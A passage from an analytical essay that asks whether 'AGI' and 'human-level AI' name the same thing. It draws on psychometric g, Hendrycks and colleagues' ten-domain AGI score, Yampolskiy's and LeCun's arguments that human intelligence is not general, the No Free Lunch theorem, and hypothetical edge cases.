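Forecasts can differ by decades depending on the question. Sarma and colleagues report a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave median dates of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for the full automation of labour. They say full automation is later because it also requires companies to deploy the machines. But deployment can't fully explain the gap if the question about full automation resembled the one in the 2017 survey, which asked only when machines *could* be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply. The 2017 survey called its two questions "logically similar", so part of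 the 69-year gap may reflect how people react to a question about jobs rather than a difference in the machines they have in mind.

Even careful writers mix up the standards. Sarma and colleagues define high-level machine intelligence in one place as machines outperforming humans at every task, and in another as machines carrying out most professions as well as a typical human. Language models drafted most of their report, which the human researchers checked. They also describe policy exercises from 2024 in which participants' recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

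### The argument from the only known example

Someone who thinks AGI and human-level AI are the same thing can accept that "human level" needs a more exact definition. The best argument for this view starts with how we got the idea of general intelligence. We noticed that people can learn a trade, follow an argument, plan a journey and explain a joke, and that no other animal or machine could do all of this. We called whatever lets people do it "general intelligence".

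A definition of AGI based on breadth alone doesn't specify which tasks matter, how well a system must do them, or how many it may fail. A human standard settles this by requiring a system to do the tasks people do, as well as people do them, with gaps only where people have them. On this view, a machine with broad abilities well below human level would have some of what general intelligence requires but would not be generally intelligent.

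Hendrycks and colleagues make this argument explicitly, writing that to turn their definition into a test, we must look to "the only existing example of general intelligence", which is humans. Serpico and Frixione (2018), in *Can the g Factor Play a Role in Artificial General Intelligence Research?*, describe a related argument about engineering. Franklin and colleagues held that biological minds are the only examples of control systems flexible enough for human-level intelligence, so copying them is a good strategy, although another design might also work. The AI researcher Pei Wang replied that computers differ from people in many fundamental ways, so a designer should decide where a machine needs to resemble the human mind and why.

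Wang's reply applies to definitions as well as designs. Life on Earth is the only life we know of, and all its cells use DNA, but a biologist who found something on another planet that grew, reproduced and evolved without DNA could still conclude that it was alive. The known example does limit how we can define life, because a definition that excluded bacteria would be wrong. Similarly, a definition of general intelligence that excluded people would define something else. This shows that people must fall inside the definition, but not that human level is the minimum or that every human ability is necessary.

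A defender can answer that biologists have a theory of which features of living things matter, and that we need a similar theory for intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues think psychology provides one.

### What psychologists mean by general intelligence

Goertzel liked the term AGI for echoing the *g* factor, which goes back to 1904. That year, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. As *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* recounts, later researchers found the same pattern in many sets of tests and many populations. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold and use *g*, or the general factor, to summarise it as a single score for each person.

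Suppose a large group of people takes five tests, and the correlation between every pair of tests is 0.5 (0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one). The weighted sum of the five standardised scores that varies most from person to person is the one that weights them equally. It accounts for (1 + 4 × 0.5)/5, or 60%, of the total variation in scores. If the correlations were 0.25, it would account for 40%. In real tests on people, the figure is usually between 40% and 60%.

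The *g* factor is well supported as a statistic. Independently constructed sets of tests produce *g* scores that correlate at more than 0.95, and *g* predicts school and job performance. Its cause is much less clear. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy, and later researchers have proposed processing speed or working memory. But the positive correlations among tests could also arise without any general mechanism. Each test may draw on many small mental processes, so that any two tests share some of them. Or abilities may help one another develop, as when a child who reads well picks up more vocabulary and can then read harder books.

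Serpico and Frixione conclude that AGI researchers cannot safely rely on *g*. The statistic describes how people in a population differ, not what goes on in one person's head. If everyone had exactly the same abilities, scores would not vary, so there would be no *g*, but people could be just as intelligent as they are now.

Language models also have a *g* factor, and it is stronger than the human one. Ilić (2023) analysed the scores of 1,232 models on one public leaderboard and 88 on another, and found that one factor accounted for 85% of the variation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* found 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. Part of that 90% arises because later models did better than early ones at everything, but the figure was still 77% after a correction for release dates. According to the paper, AI models exhibit general intelligence in strictly psychometric terms.

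A strong *g* can't be enough to make these models AGI, because it means only that the models which do better on one test also do better on the others. That could be true of a group of models that ranged from terrible to poor. In psychology, *g* describes how abilities correlate, but a system has to have the abilities themselves to be AGI. Researchers also dispute what the models' scores measure. A later study by Ilić and Gignac, which *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* discusses, concluded that they measure achievement rather than intelligence, because the models did best on tasks resembling acquired knowledge and showed little sign of reasoning about new problems.

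### Ten domains and a score

Hendrycks and colleagues base their definition on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory rather than on *g* alone. The theory arranges mental abilities in a hierarchy, with *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and acquired knowledge in the middle, and many narrow abilities at the bottom. It comes from more than a century of statistical work on test scores, and they note that almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow it, explicitly or implicitly.

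They adapt the broad abilities into ten domains worth ten points each and add up the points to get an "AGI score" out of 100%.

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to writing essays | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
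| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving new problems, planning, working out what others believe | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and without invention | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
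| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

The domains exclude bodily skills, and they cover understanding other people's feelings but not caring about them.

Many of the tests are easy for people. In one, the system has to judge whether a shopper who picks up a sealed can of crisps is likely to know that the crisps inside are mouldy. To test long-term memory storage, the tester might show the system a film and ask about its plot a week later, or give it a rule for formatting documents and later check whether it still follows the rule without a reminder. Both models scored zero in this domain. Users compensate by pasting all the relevant information into each conversation, but Hendrycks and colleagues object that this is expensive and fails on work that builds up over days or weeks.

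These scores describe models from 2023 and 2025. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only those two, so the scores don't show how close the models of 2026 are to AGI. The definition is a list of tasks rather than an automatic test. Anyone can grade a newer system by hand, but two graders may disagree.

Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system with full marks in nine domains and none in long-term memory storage. It would score 90% but would not be AGI, because their definition requires 100%. They say it would suffer from a kind of "amnesia" that severely limited what it could do. A system that scored 90% in every domain would have the same total, but its weaknesses would be much less serious. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the whole profile and not just the total.

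The total score is the mean of the domain scores, but a system counts as AGI only at 100%, which requires full marks in every domain. This is true for any weights, as long as none of them is zero. The choice of equal weights therefore affects a system's score but not what it needs to qualify as AGI. For example, if we merged the two long-term memory domains into one and gave the resulting nine domains equal weight, GPT-5's score would rise from 57% to 61%.

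Full marks in every area is a high standard for people too. The sample questions cover the aims of the Congress of Vienna, the role of Iran's Guardian Council, the shape of a sulphur tetrafluoride molecule, an integral, and which of two notes is higher. Many graduates would get some of these wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered all the tested areas, not just anyone with a degree.

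Some people would score at or near zero in an entire domain. A historian who was born deaf would lose most of the points for auditory processing, but she obviously has general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that they designed the test for machines and that it describes a standard person, not a condition every person has to meet. That reply is reasonable for a measuring tool, but it weakens the argument from the only known example, because the historian is also an example of general intelligence and her case shows that hearing is not a necessary part of it.

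The theory also groups abilities together because people's scores on them tend to correlate, and machines' scores may not follow the same pattern. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* removed the general factor from the scores of its 19 models. In what remained, competition mathematics correlated with advanced science questions (0.59), while school-level word problems correlated with writing computer code (0.53). Hendrycks and colleagues put both kinds of mathematics in one domain. The evidence is thin, because the sample is small and the groups are unstable. The correlation between competition mathematics and science was 0.92 among models from March 2023 to March 2024 but only 0.13 among those from the following six months. Still, nobody has shown that the human domains are the right way to divide up a machine's abilities.

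### Whether "human" names a definite standard

Majumdar makes the more basic objection that "human level" doesn't define anything. People differ in culture, education and access to tools. There is no standard set of tasks for comparing them with a machine, no agreed way to combine the results, and no fixed allowance of time or resources. Majumdar therefore calls human-level intelligence a sociological comparison and not a criterion. Majumdar adds that people's competence depends on the tasks their surroundings have prepared them for, so matching people would not show that a system is general in any formal sense.

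Majumdar replaces the usual phrase with AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B). A is the system, T is a family of tasks, μ is the probability of each task, Π is how performance is scored, and B is a budget that limits computing power, memory, practice, time and tools. To count as AGI relative to these four choices, the system must satisfy nine conditions. The breadth condition requires success on a large enough share of the tasks drawn from μ. Other conditions concern learning within a task, transfer between tasks, and judging accurately how likely the system is to succeed.

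Whether a system qualifies as AGI depends on μ, which determines how tasks are selected. If a system does one task well and another badly, it can qualify when the selected task is always the first, but not when it is always the second. The claim that a system is AGI is therefore neither true nor false unless μ is specified.

Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in μ can change whether a system qualifies, but the proof doesn't support this. A system that fails less often than we allow can still qualify after a small change in the tasks. Suppose we tolerate failure on 5% of tasks and the system fails on 2%. If we replace 6% of the tasks with one it cannot do, its failure rate rises to about 8% and it no longer qualifies. If we replace only 3%, the rate rises to just under 5% and it still qualifies.

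The paper also shows that no computer program can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it is AGI. Testers can still estimate how often a particular system succeeds at tasks they have chosen.

The best reply to Majumdar is to make the four choices using facts about people. We could collect the tasks that accountants in one country did last year and sample them in proportion to the hours they took. We could then give the machine and a group of accountants the same software and deadline, and ask clients to grade the work without knowing who did it. Whether the machine matches the median accountant would then be a factual question. Human standards that depend on the population are already useful in medicine, where the normal range for a blood test can vary with age and sex.

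Majumdar can accept this reply, because he objects to claims that leave the choices open. The same objection applies to definitions based on breadth, which also have to choose tasks and weights. Legg and Hutter's formula is exact only because they specified both. Some systems would get the same verdict on any reasonable set of choices. Deep Blue would fail, and a machine that beat the best expert at every task for less money would pass.

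The reply does leave us with many human levels instead of one. Hendrycks and colleagues chose educated adults, ten domains and equal weights, but set no limit on computing costs. Müller and Bostrom used professions as their standard, and the 2017 survey added a condition on price. People are the only known example of general intelligence, but that doesn't help us choose among these standards, because all of them are drawn from people. Once someone picks one of these levels and calls it AGI, "AGI is human-level AI" becomes true, but someone who picks another level will apply the same word to different machines.

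## The argument that human intelligence is not general

The argument from the only known example depends on the assumption that people are generally intelligent. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020) denies this in *Human ≠ AGI*. He asks us to imagine trying out a company's new AI and finding that it can't multiply 317 by 913 or remember a phone number. The company explains that the AI is human-level, and that most people can't do those things either.

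### Yampolskiy's three steps

His argument runs as follows:

1. An agent is general only if it can learn anything that another agent can learn.
2. Other agents can learn some things that no human can learn without the help of a computer.
3. So humans are not general, and a machine that only matches them is not an AGI.

For the second step, Yampolskiy lists things that narrow AI programs could already do in 2020, such as estimating a speaker's face from a voice recording, working out a password from the sound of typing, and telling from a photograph of the retina whether a person smoked. He also borrows examples from Chollet, who notes that people cannot handle spaces of four or more dimensions, and that when they have to find the longest route through a set of points instead of the shortest, they do worse than if they went to the farthest remaining point each time. *On the Differences between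 Human and Machine Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2021), a later version of the argument, adds the mathematician Richard Hamming's remark that since dogs can smell odours we can't, it should not surprise us if there are also thoughts we can't think.

These examples vary in strength. Yampolskiy cites what programs have achieved, not failed attempts to teach people the same skills. People also have some of these skills to a degree. Most of us can guess a caller's sex and rough age from the voice, which is part of what we would learn from seeing the face. Another of Chollet's examples, multiplying ten-digit numbers, is very hard to do in one's head but only tedious on paper. The argument also depends on whom we compare with the machine. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, an online essay, argues that people with computers, or people working together in organisations, are closer to general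 intelligence than any individual.

Still, the second step holds given practical limits. Yampolskiy suggests estimating how fast a person could work through a task and showing that even a life of 120 years would be too short. Suppose a program does a billion multiplications to analyse one photograph of a retina. A person who did one multiplication every ten seconds, without sleeping, would need about 317 years.

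The first step is much more demanding, and Yampolskiy himself describes a weaker kind of generality. Humans can't learn to speak animal "languages" and animals can't learn chess, but he regards each species as general within its own limited set of domains. He also concedes that an AGI restricted to the "domains and capacity of human expertise" would be the same as human-level AI. This restriction covers both breadth and depth, so a machine that worked only in human domains but played chess better than any human would not meet it, because it would exceed human capacity.

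Yampolskiy thinks that without the restriction, AGI would be the same as superintelligence, because a system that could learn anything learnable could do whatever a superintelligence does. He says this settles, "from definitions", the debate about how quickly AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, in favor of a "hard", or very fast, takeoff. This doesn't follow, because the debate is about the time between human-level AI and superintelligence, not between AGI and superintelligence. Yampolskiy himself defines human-level AI and superintelligence separately, and we can't learn from a definition how long it would take to get from one to the other.

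### LeCun's rewired optic nerve

Yampolskiy takes his most detailed example from Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning. In a 2019 interview on the AI Podcast, LeCun said that about a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. He imagined cutting a baby's optic nerve and inserting a device that rearranges the signals into one fixed, random order. The device would destroy no information, because the order never changes. But LeCun was sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people.

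His reason was that neurons in the visual part of the brain connect mainly to their neighbours. This normally works well, because neighbouring points in an image usually belong to the same object. After the shuffle, signals from two neighbouring points would reach neurons that are far apart and unconnected. The brain's wiring therefore has a built-in assumption about the world, which the device makes false.

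Nobody has done this experiment, and LeCun called it only "quasi-mathematical". But his reasoning is plausible, and some machines would not have the same difficulty. A neural network that connects every input to every unit in its first layer learns shuffled images as well as ordinary ones, because the order of the inputs makes no difference. However, it usually needs more examples to learn ordinary images than a network designed on the assumption that neighbouring points belong together.

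LeCun also made a counting argument. Suppose each fibre is either on or off, and the brain has to answer yes or no to each possible image. With three fibres there are 2³ = 8 images, and 2⁸ = 256 ways to divide them into yes and no. With a million fibres there are 2^1,000,000 images and 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to divide them. The brain can compute only a tiny fraction of these, so LeCun called people "ridiculously specialized".

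This argument proves too much, because it applies to every machine as well. A computer with a trillion bits of memory has 2^1,000,000,000,000 possible states, so it can hold at most that many different rules for dividing up the images. The exponent in that number has 13 digits, while the number of possible rules is 2^(2^1,000,000), whose exponent has more than 300,000 digits. If missing nearly all of these rules makes people specialised, then any computer we could build is specialised too. The optic nerve is the better example because it involves a task that a human brain would learn badly and a fairly simple machine would not.

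LeCun thinks we feel general only because we can't imagine the tasks that are beyond us. We can measure the pressure and temperature of a gas, for example, but the movements of its molecules may have a structure that we are not wired to perceive. His interviewer replied that people are still impressive because they can learn in so many domains and combine what they learn.

Yampolskiy relies on LeCun but treats AGI as a possible kind of machine, far above the human level, whereas LeCun thinks the term is just a bad name for the human level. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun called the term "kind of a misnomer" and said that Meta, where he then worked, preferred "Advanced Machine Intelligence". In the 2019 interview he was content with "human level".

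### People as specialists

LeCun and three co-authors developed this position in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., February 2026). They discuss two reasons for calling people general. One is that an educated adult can do many different things, such as planning, moving around and thinking abstractly. The other is that a person can specialise in almost anything, from plumbing to medicine. They consider both reasons circular, because we define generality by what people can do and then treat people as the model of it.

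Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the best chess player of all time. He shows how far a human can adapt to chess, but computers play much better, and writing a program that beats him is no longer hard. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other people, and that humans in general are bad at it.

This example is more about depth than breadth. Carlsen did learn chess, and someone who can learn thousands of things has a wide range even if machines easily beat them at each one. The example counts against human breadth only if we set the standard for each task at the level of the best machine, and by that standard nobody can play chess.

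Psychologists have found more direct evidence that human skills are narrow. In *Emergence is Overrated*, the philosopher Daniel Kilov (2026) reviews a 1980 experiment in which people had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. The participants had first read a story about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of his army along different roads. When the story was part of a memory task and nobody mentioned that it might help, only 3 of 15 people found the solution. Everyone found it in a version where the researchers told them to use the story as a hint.

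Experts have similar limits. Radiologists, who spend their careers searching images, were no better than other people at finding Waldo in *Where's Waldo?* pictures. In a study of bridge, more expert players found it harder to adapt to arbitrary rule changes. This finding gives some reason to doubt Legg and Hutter's assumption that Kasparov would still be formidable if the rules of chess changed.

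But these studies show only that learning one skill often helps little with another. Yampolskiy's second step requires tasks that people cannot learn at all, and a radiologist could presumably learn to find Waldo with practice. Kilov also reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to Goldfeder and colleagues. He argues that if we accept people as intelligent despite their brittle, specialised skills, we should accept that a machine made of millions of specialised modules could have general intelligence too.

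### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI by whether a system must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and by which tasks count. The tasks may be anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. Under OpenAI's charter, for example, a system must do valuable work that people now do, while Chollet's definition is about learning across a human range of tasks.

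They then reject the best-known definitions for failing at least one of three requirements. A definition must be feasible, so they reject Legg and Hutter's, which covers every computable environment. It must be consistent, so they reject Hendrycks and colleagues', which treats the range of a well-educated adult as general. And it must be testable, which they think rules out OpenAI's, because testers would need an ever-growing list of benchmarks.

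They propose replacing AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which is intelligence "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and of adapting to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns new tasks. The system doesn't have to be good at everything at once. They expect specialised systems to get the best results and say, for example, that protein folding and laundry should be handled by different AIs.

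Goldfeder and colleagues avoid the word "general", but their proposal keeps most of what people wanted from AGI. A system that could learn to outdo people at anything they do, and could learn other useful things as well, would have a broader range of abilities than any person. Their proposal is also no easier to test than the definitions they reject. As with Chollet's definition, testers have to choose the new tasks, and Goldfeder and colleagues don't define which tasks outside the human range are useful.

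### The No Free Lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues base their claim that nothing can be good at literally everything on the No Free Lunch theorem, a family of results that David Wolpert and William Macready published in the 1990s. The version Streeter gives covers all functions from one finite set to another and treats each as equally likely. On that assumption, no method does better than any other on average.

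Suppose, for example, that a lamp is either on or off each day for four days, and that all 16 possible histories are equally likely. We see that it is on for the first three days and have to predict the fourth. Only two histories fit what we saw, one in which the lamp stays on and one in which it goes off. We therefore have a 50% chance of being right whether we predict that the pattern will continue or that it will break. The same is true whatever we see on the first three days, so experience doesn't help us predict the fourth.

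*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) compares two scientists who test the same prediction methods on data not used to train them. One then uses the method that predicted best, and the other uses the one that predicted worst. Averaged over all possible problems, the two scientists do equally well.

The no free lunch theorem assumes that every pattern is equally likely, which isn't true of the world we live in. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) show in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that this assumption makes nearly all data random. If we choose a string of bits by tossing coins, the chance that some program at least 20 bits shorter can print it is less than one in 500,000. Real data are usually much easier to compress, and data from very different sources share some structure.

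Goldblum and colleagues tested this with convolutional networks, whose design suits photographs because it assumes that neighbouring points are related. (LeCun compared the wiring of the visual brain to such a network.) They turned tables of data, including airline delays, into images with no meaningful spatial arrangement. The networks still fitted the correct labels better than random ones, and a mathematical bound on their errors showed that they had learned something that would carry over to new cases. The networks were useful well outside vision because they also favour simple patterns.

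Wolpert would add that knowing the world is not random isn't enough. A method does well only if its assumptions match the world's actual structure, and the theorem does not identify those assumptions. The theorem does show that every successful learner is specialised in one sense, because it relies on assumptions that would fail in some possible world. But it leaves open the possibility that a single learner with suitable assumptions could handle nearly everything that people, or anyone else in our universe, would want it to do.

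Goldfeder and colleagues also make a version of the argument based on resources. A system with a fixed amount of energy can devote more of it to each task if it has fewer tasks, so a specialist should beat a generalist. *No free lunch theorem is irrelevant*, an online essay, accepts something close to this but points out that it is not the original theorem and doesn't say how much better the specialist will be, so the advantage could be tiny. The argument also works best if each task needs separate effort, whereas someone who has learned algebra does not have to start again to learn physics. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure, but can do harm when they compete for the system's capacity.

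The theorem causes more trouble for Yampolskiy. Goldblum and colleagues describe a version in which every learner, however good, has some task on which it will probably do badly while another learner gets everything right. If a general agent must be able to learn anything that another agent can learn, no agent seems to be general. AGI would then be impossible rather than equal to superintelligence.

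Yampolskiy thinks an AI can escape the theorem by containing many algorithms and choosing among them. But Wolpert's two scientists do that too, and Wolpert points out that a fixed set of methods with a rule for choosing among them is itself a learning method, so the theorem still applies. A better solution would be to limit the definition to tasks that could come up in our universe. Chollet does this with "universality", which he describes as a wider ability than the human-centred one he calls "generality".

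### The reply from Hassabis and Musk

The dispute became public in December 2025, after LeCun said on a podcast that the concept of general intelligence was "complete BS" and that human generality was an illusion. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Elon Musk posted that Hassabis was right.

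Hassabis argues that human intelligence is general in a weaker sense than Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence. He agrees that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the problems it is learning, and that Carlsen does not play perfect chess. But he claims that a general system has an architecture that could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains are approximately general in this sense. He compares them to Turing machines, idealised computers with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation.

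Hassabis also thinks that chess supports his side. He says it is amazing that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, science and the Boeing 747. This is a good answer to Goldfeder and colleagues, who say that people adapt well only within the range of tasks they evolved to handle. Our ancestors didn't need to design aircraft, so either people can adapt well outside that range or the range is very wide. LeCun could still answer that people invent things that suit their own minds, and that our inventions don't show what we are unable to conceive of.

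The comparison with Turing machines is less convincing. A patient person with enough paper could follow any program by hand, including the one that takes 317 years to analyse a photograph of a retina, but doing so wouldn't teach them to recognise a smoker's eye. A laptop is also an approximate Turing machine, so if this were enough for generality, the laptop would be as general as a person. Hassabis sets a higher standard, that the system must be able to *learn* anything computable, but a system that can run every program can't necessarily find the right one from experience.

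Goldfeder and colleagues reply that it is far from obvious that brains are even approximately Turing machines, and that it would not matter if they were, because people have limited time, memory and attention and can deal with only "a tiny sliver of possible problems". This is a fair objection to a claim about what people could do with unlimited resources. But every machine that anyone builds will have limits too. If limits mean that people are not general, then no such machine will be general either, however far it surpasses people.

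### What "general" has to cover

Hassabis and LeCun agreed on some things that matter more in practice. Fortune (2026) reported from Davos in January that both thought the language models of the time were not a path to human-level intelligence. They also seem to agree on most of the facts about people: humans learn an unusually wide range of things with limited brains, and machines do some tasks far better. Hassabis could accept Yampolskiy's second step, at least for people with ordinary lifespans, and still reject the conclusion.

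He would have to reject the first step, which sets how much an agent must be able to learn to count as general, and most of the disagreement depends on that threshold.

| What a general agent must be able to learn | Are people general? | How AGI compares with human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| Anything that any other agent can learn | No | AGI is probably impossible |
| Anything computable, given unlimited time and memory | Perhaps | AGI could be slower and weaker than people in practice |
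| Anything useful in our universe | Only partly | AGI is broader |
| Anything people can learn | Yes | The same, if AGI must also perform as well as people |

The last row contains Yampolskiy's concession. It also fits the definition of AGI that Hassabis gives elsewhere, quoted by Goldfeder and colleagues, as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". This definition makes people general without appealing to Turing machines, but only because it takes its list of tasks from what people can do. Goldfeder and colleagues object to this circularity.

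Yampolskiy gives little reason to accept his first step, which uses "general" much more strictly than people ordinarily do. A general store doesn't sell everything, and a general practitioner can't treat every disease. Goertzel and Pennachin's definition of AGI requires the ability to solve a variety of problems, not all problems, and people meet that condition. So tasks that no human can learn don't show that human intelligence isn't general.

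But Yampolskiy doesn't need such a strong premise to separate AGI from human-level AI. If an agent can be general without being able to learn everything, then two general agents can differ in what they can learn. A machine could learn a great variety of things, including many that no person could, and still fail at some that people find easy. It would be general for the same reason people are, but it would not be at human level.

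## Cases that meet one definition and fail the other

If AGI and human-level AI are the same thing, no system can be one without being the other, so a single clear exception would show that they differ. Of the four possible exceptions considered here, three are imaginary and one is a real medical condition.

### An exact copy of an average person

Suppose engineers scan an average person's brain and run a simulation so exact that it answers every question as that person would. The simulation is human-level in the most literal sense. It can also plan a holiday, follow a film and learn a new card game, so if people have general intelligence, it does too.

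Ana's copy would still fail most of the definitions that use people as the measure. Müller and Bostrom require a system to be able to do most human professions, and the copy can't, because Ana has only one. Hendrycks and colleagues require a score of 100% across ten domains, and the copy, like Ana, would get some of their questions wrong. On Morris and colleagues' scale, it would be an Emerging AGI if testers chose mostly professional tasks, because Ana is unskilled at nearly all of them, but it might be a Competent AGI if they chose everyday ones.

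The copy does meet one standard that almost everything else fails, which the philosopher Susan Schneider calls "strict AGI". A system meets it if its behaviour on ordinary cognitive tasks is indistinguishable from a normal human's (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, 2026). Schneider points out that today's chatbots would have to get worse at some things to qualify, because they already do them better than people. Since a machine can fail by being too capable, the standard tests resemblance to people better than it tests general intelligence.

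A company could also run ten thousand copies of Ana and train each one for a different job. Together they would pass Nilsson's employment test, although no single copy would. Each copy could retrain for many of the other jobs, so the workforce would not be a bundle of narrow programs. Whether this counts as human-level intelligence depends on whether the system being judged is one copy or the whole workforce.

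### A person who cannot form new memories

An engineer with profound amnesia might speak normally, reason well and remember what she learned before her illness, but forget anything new within minutes. She would score zero on long-term memory storage, so a machine with her abilities would not be an AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues' definition.

David Duffy, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, compared language models to people with Korsakoff syndrome, a disorder that damages memory. He added that such a deficit doesn't mean someone lacks general intelligence, and most people would still call a person with the disorder generally intelligent. If he is right, a mind can be general and still fail a human standard meant to define AGI.

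Someone who equates the two concepts could reply that memory is more central to intelligence than hearing, which the deaf historian lacks. Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills, and the engineer can't keep any skill she acquires. This reply has some force, but it implies that she lost her general intelligence when she fell ill, although she can still work through a difficult problem. They could also reply that her illness blocks an ability that humans normally have, whereas a machine without lasting memory never had it. But then two systems with the same abilities would be classified differently because of their histories, and definitions of AGI are supposed to be about what a system can do.

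### An alien whose abilities barely overlap ours

A hypothetical species lives in the clouds of a giant planet. It navigates by electric fields, predicts storms weeks ahead, coordinates in groups of thousands and quickly learns to exploit new currents. It has no numbers or writing and has never met a solid object.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information, and call it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. The creatures have general intelligence by this definition. They would score close to zero on Hendrycks and colleagues' test, and their abilities would hardly register on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, whose top two levels take their tasks from human life. Calling them below human level would be misleading, since a person in their clouds would do just as badly. Chilson and Schwitzgebel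 similarly argue that dolphins would be unfair to judge us by how well we communicate through echolocation.

We might not recognise such a mind. To see that a creature is achieving its goals, we need some idea of what those goals are, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel admit that we struggle to understand even an octopus's. This makes the creatures' intelligence hard to detect but doesn't reduce it. The case also doesn't depend on biology, because nothing obvious prevents engineers from building a machine with a similar range of abilities.

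### An expert that fails at something a child can do

The last system proves theorems, diagnoses rare diseases and drafts contracts better than almost any specialist. But it loses track of a ball hidden under one of three cups when someone slowly slides the cups around, even though a young child can follow it.

A system could be above the human level in most fields and below it in one. Morris and colleagues would rate it an Expert AGI or higher, because their levels require a standard of performance on most cognitive tasks, not all. Hendrycks and colleagues would not call it an AGI. A single answer to whether it is "at human level" would leave out the important difference between fields.

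The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that a bizarre failure on one or a few tasks isn't by itself evidence against general intelligence. People fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that they are unintelligent. They also describe work by Ilyas and colleagues (2019) on image classifiers, programs that label pictures. A tiny change to a picture, invisible to people, can make a classifier give an absurd label. Ilyas and colleagues found that the classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the data that people cannot see. Errors that seemed to show a total lack of understanding were partly due to the classifiers' use of these features.

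This is a good defence against a single failure, but a tester still needs to find out how far the weakness extends. If the system only has trouble with images of cups, the gap hardly matters. But if it can't keep track of any changing situation, it will also fail at running a hospital ward, and it has less breadth than its list of successes suggests.

| Case | Solves a variety of problems | Morris and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues | Strict AGI |
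|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of an average person | Yes | Emerging or Competent | No | Yes |
| Person with amnesia | Yes | Unclear, because they require learning | No | No |
| Alien | Yes | Probably none | No | No |
| Uneven expert | Yes | Expert or higher | No | No |

The alien is the clearest exception to the claim that AGI and human-level AI are the same. Defenders of the claim can answer it only by insisting that "general" means general across human tasks, which makes the claim true by definition. The uneven expert matters more in practice, because several people said in 2026 that a similar machine already existed.

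### The argument in Nature

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a Nature comment, "Does AI already have human-level intelligence?", that it does. They work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science, and Erika Johnson, writing for their university, says the comment came out of a year of discussion.

They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". In their account, general intelligence requires enough breadth (abilities in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and enough depth (strong performance within those domains). They think any exact threshold would be arbitrary, so they set none and rely on clear cases. People have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator doesn't, even if it is very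 good at arithmetic.

Much of their argument consists of removing requirements. On their account, general intelligence does not require:

- perfection, since human experts make mistakes in their own fields;
- mastery of every kind of task, since no individual has it;
- a humanlike way of thinking, since the brain is only one possible design;
- superintelligence, since people don't have that either.

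They also reject the requirement that a system have a body. The physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and his intelligence was not in doubt. They don't require a system to set its own goals either. They compare language models to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as answering accurately but only when asked.

Having set these requirements aside, Chen and colleagues look at evidence in tiers of increasing difficulty. The Turing-test tier covers basic literacy and ordinary conversation. Another team at the same university reported in March 2025 that judges picked the language model GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual humans. The expert tier includes gold-medal results at academic olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which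 very few people ever make. Chen and colleagues say that the best models have reached the first two tiers, and that we credit other people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

The argument is strongest when it compares machines with individual people. Critics often demand that a machine never invent a fact, or that it make great discoveries, and hardly anyone would be intelligent by those standards. But the comment moves between two questions. *Turing cycles* (2026), a philosophical blog post, objects that it treats "general intelligence", "AGI" and "human-level" intelligence as the same thing. The post argues that human-level intelligence is a tangle of related abilities, so the answer to the question in the comment's title may be yes in one sense and no in another.

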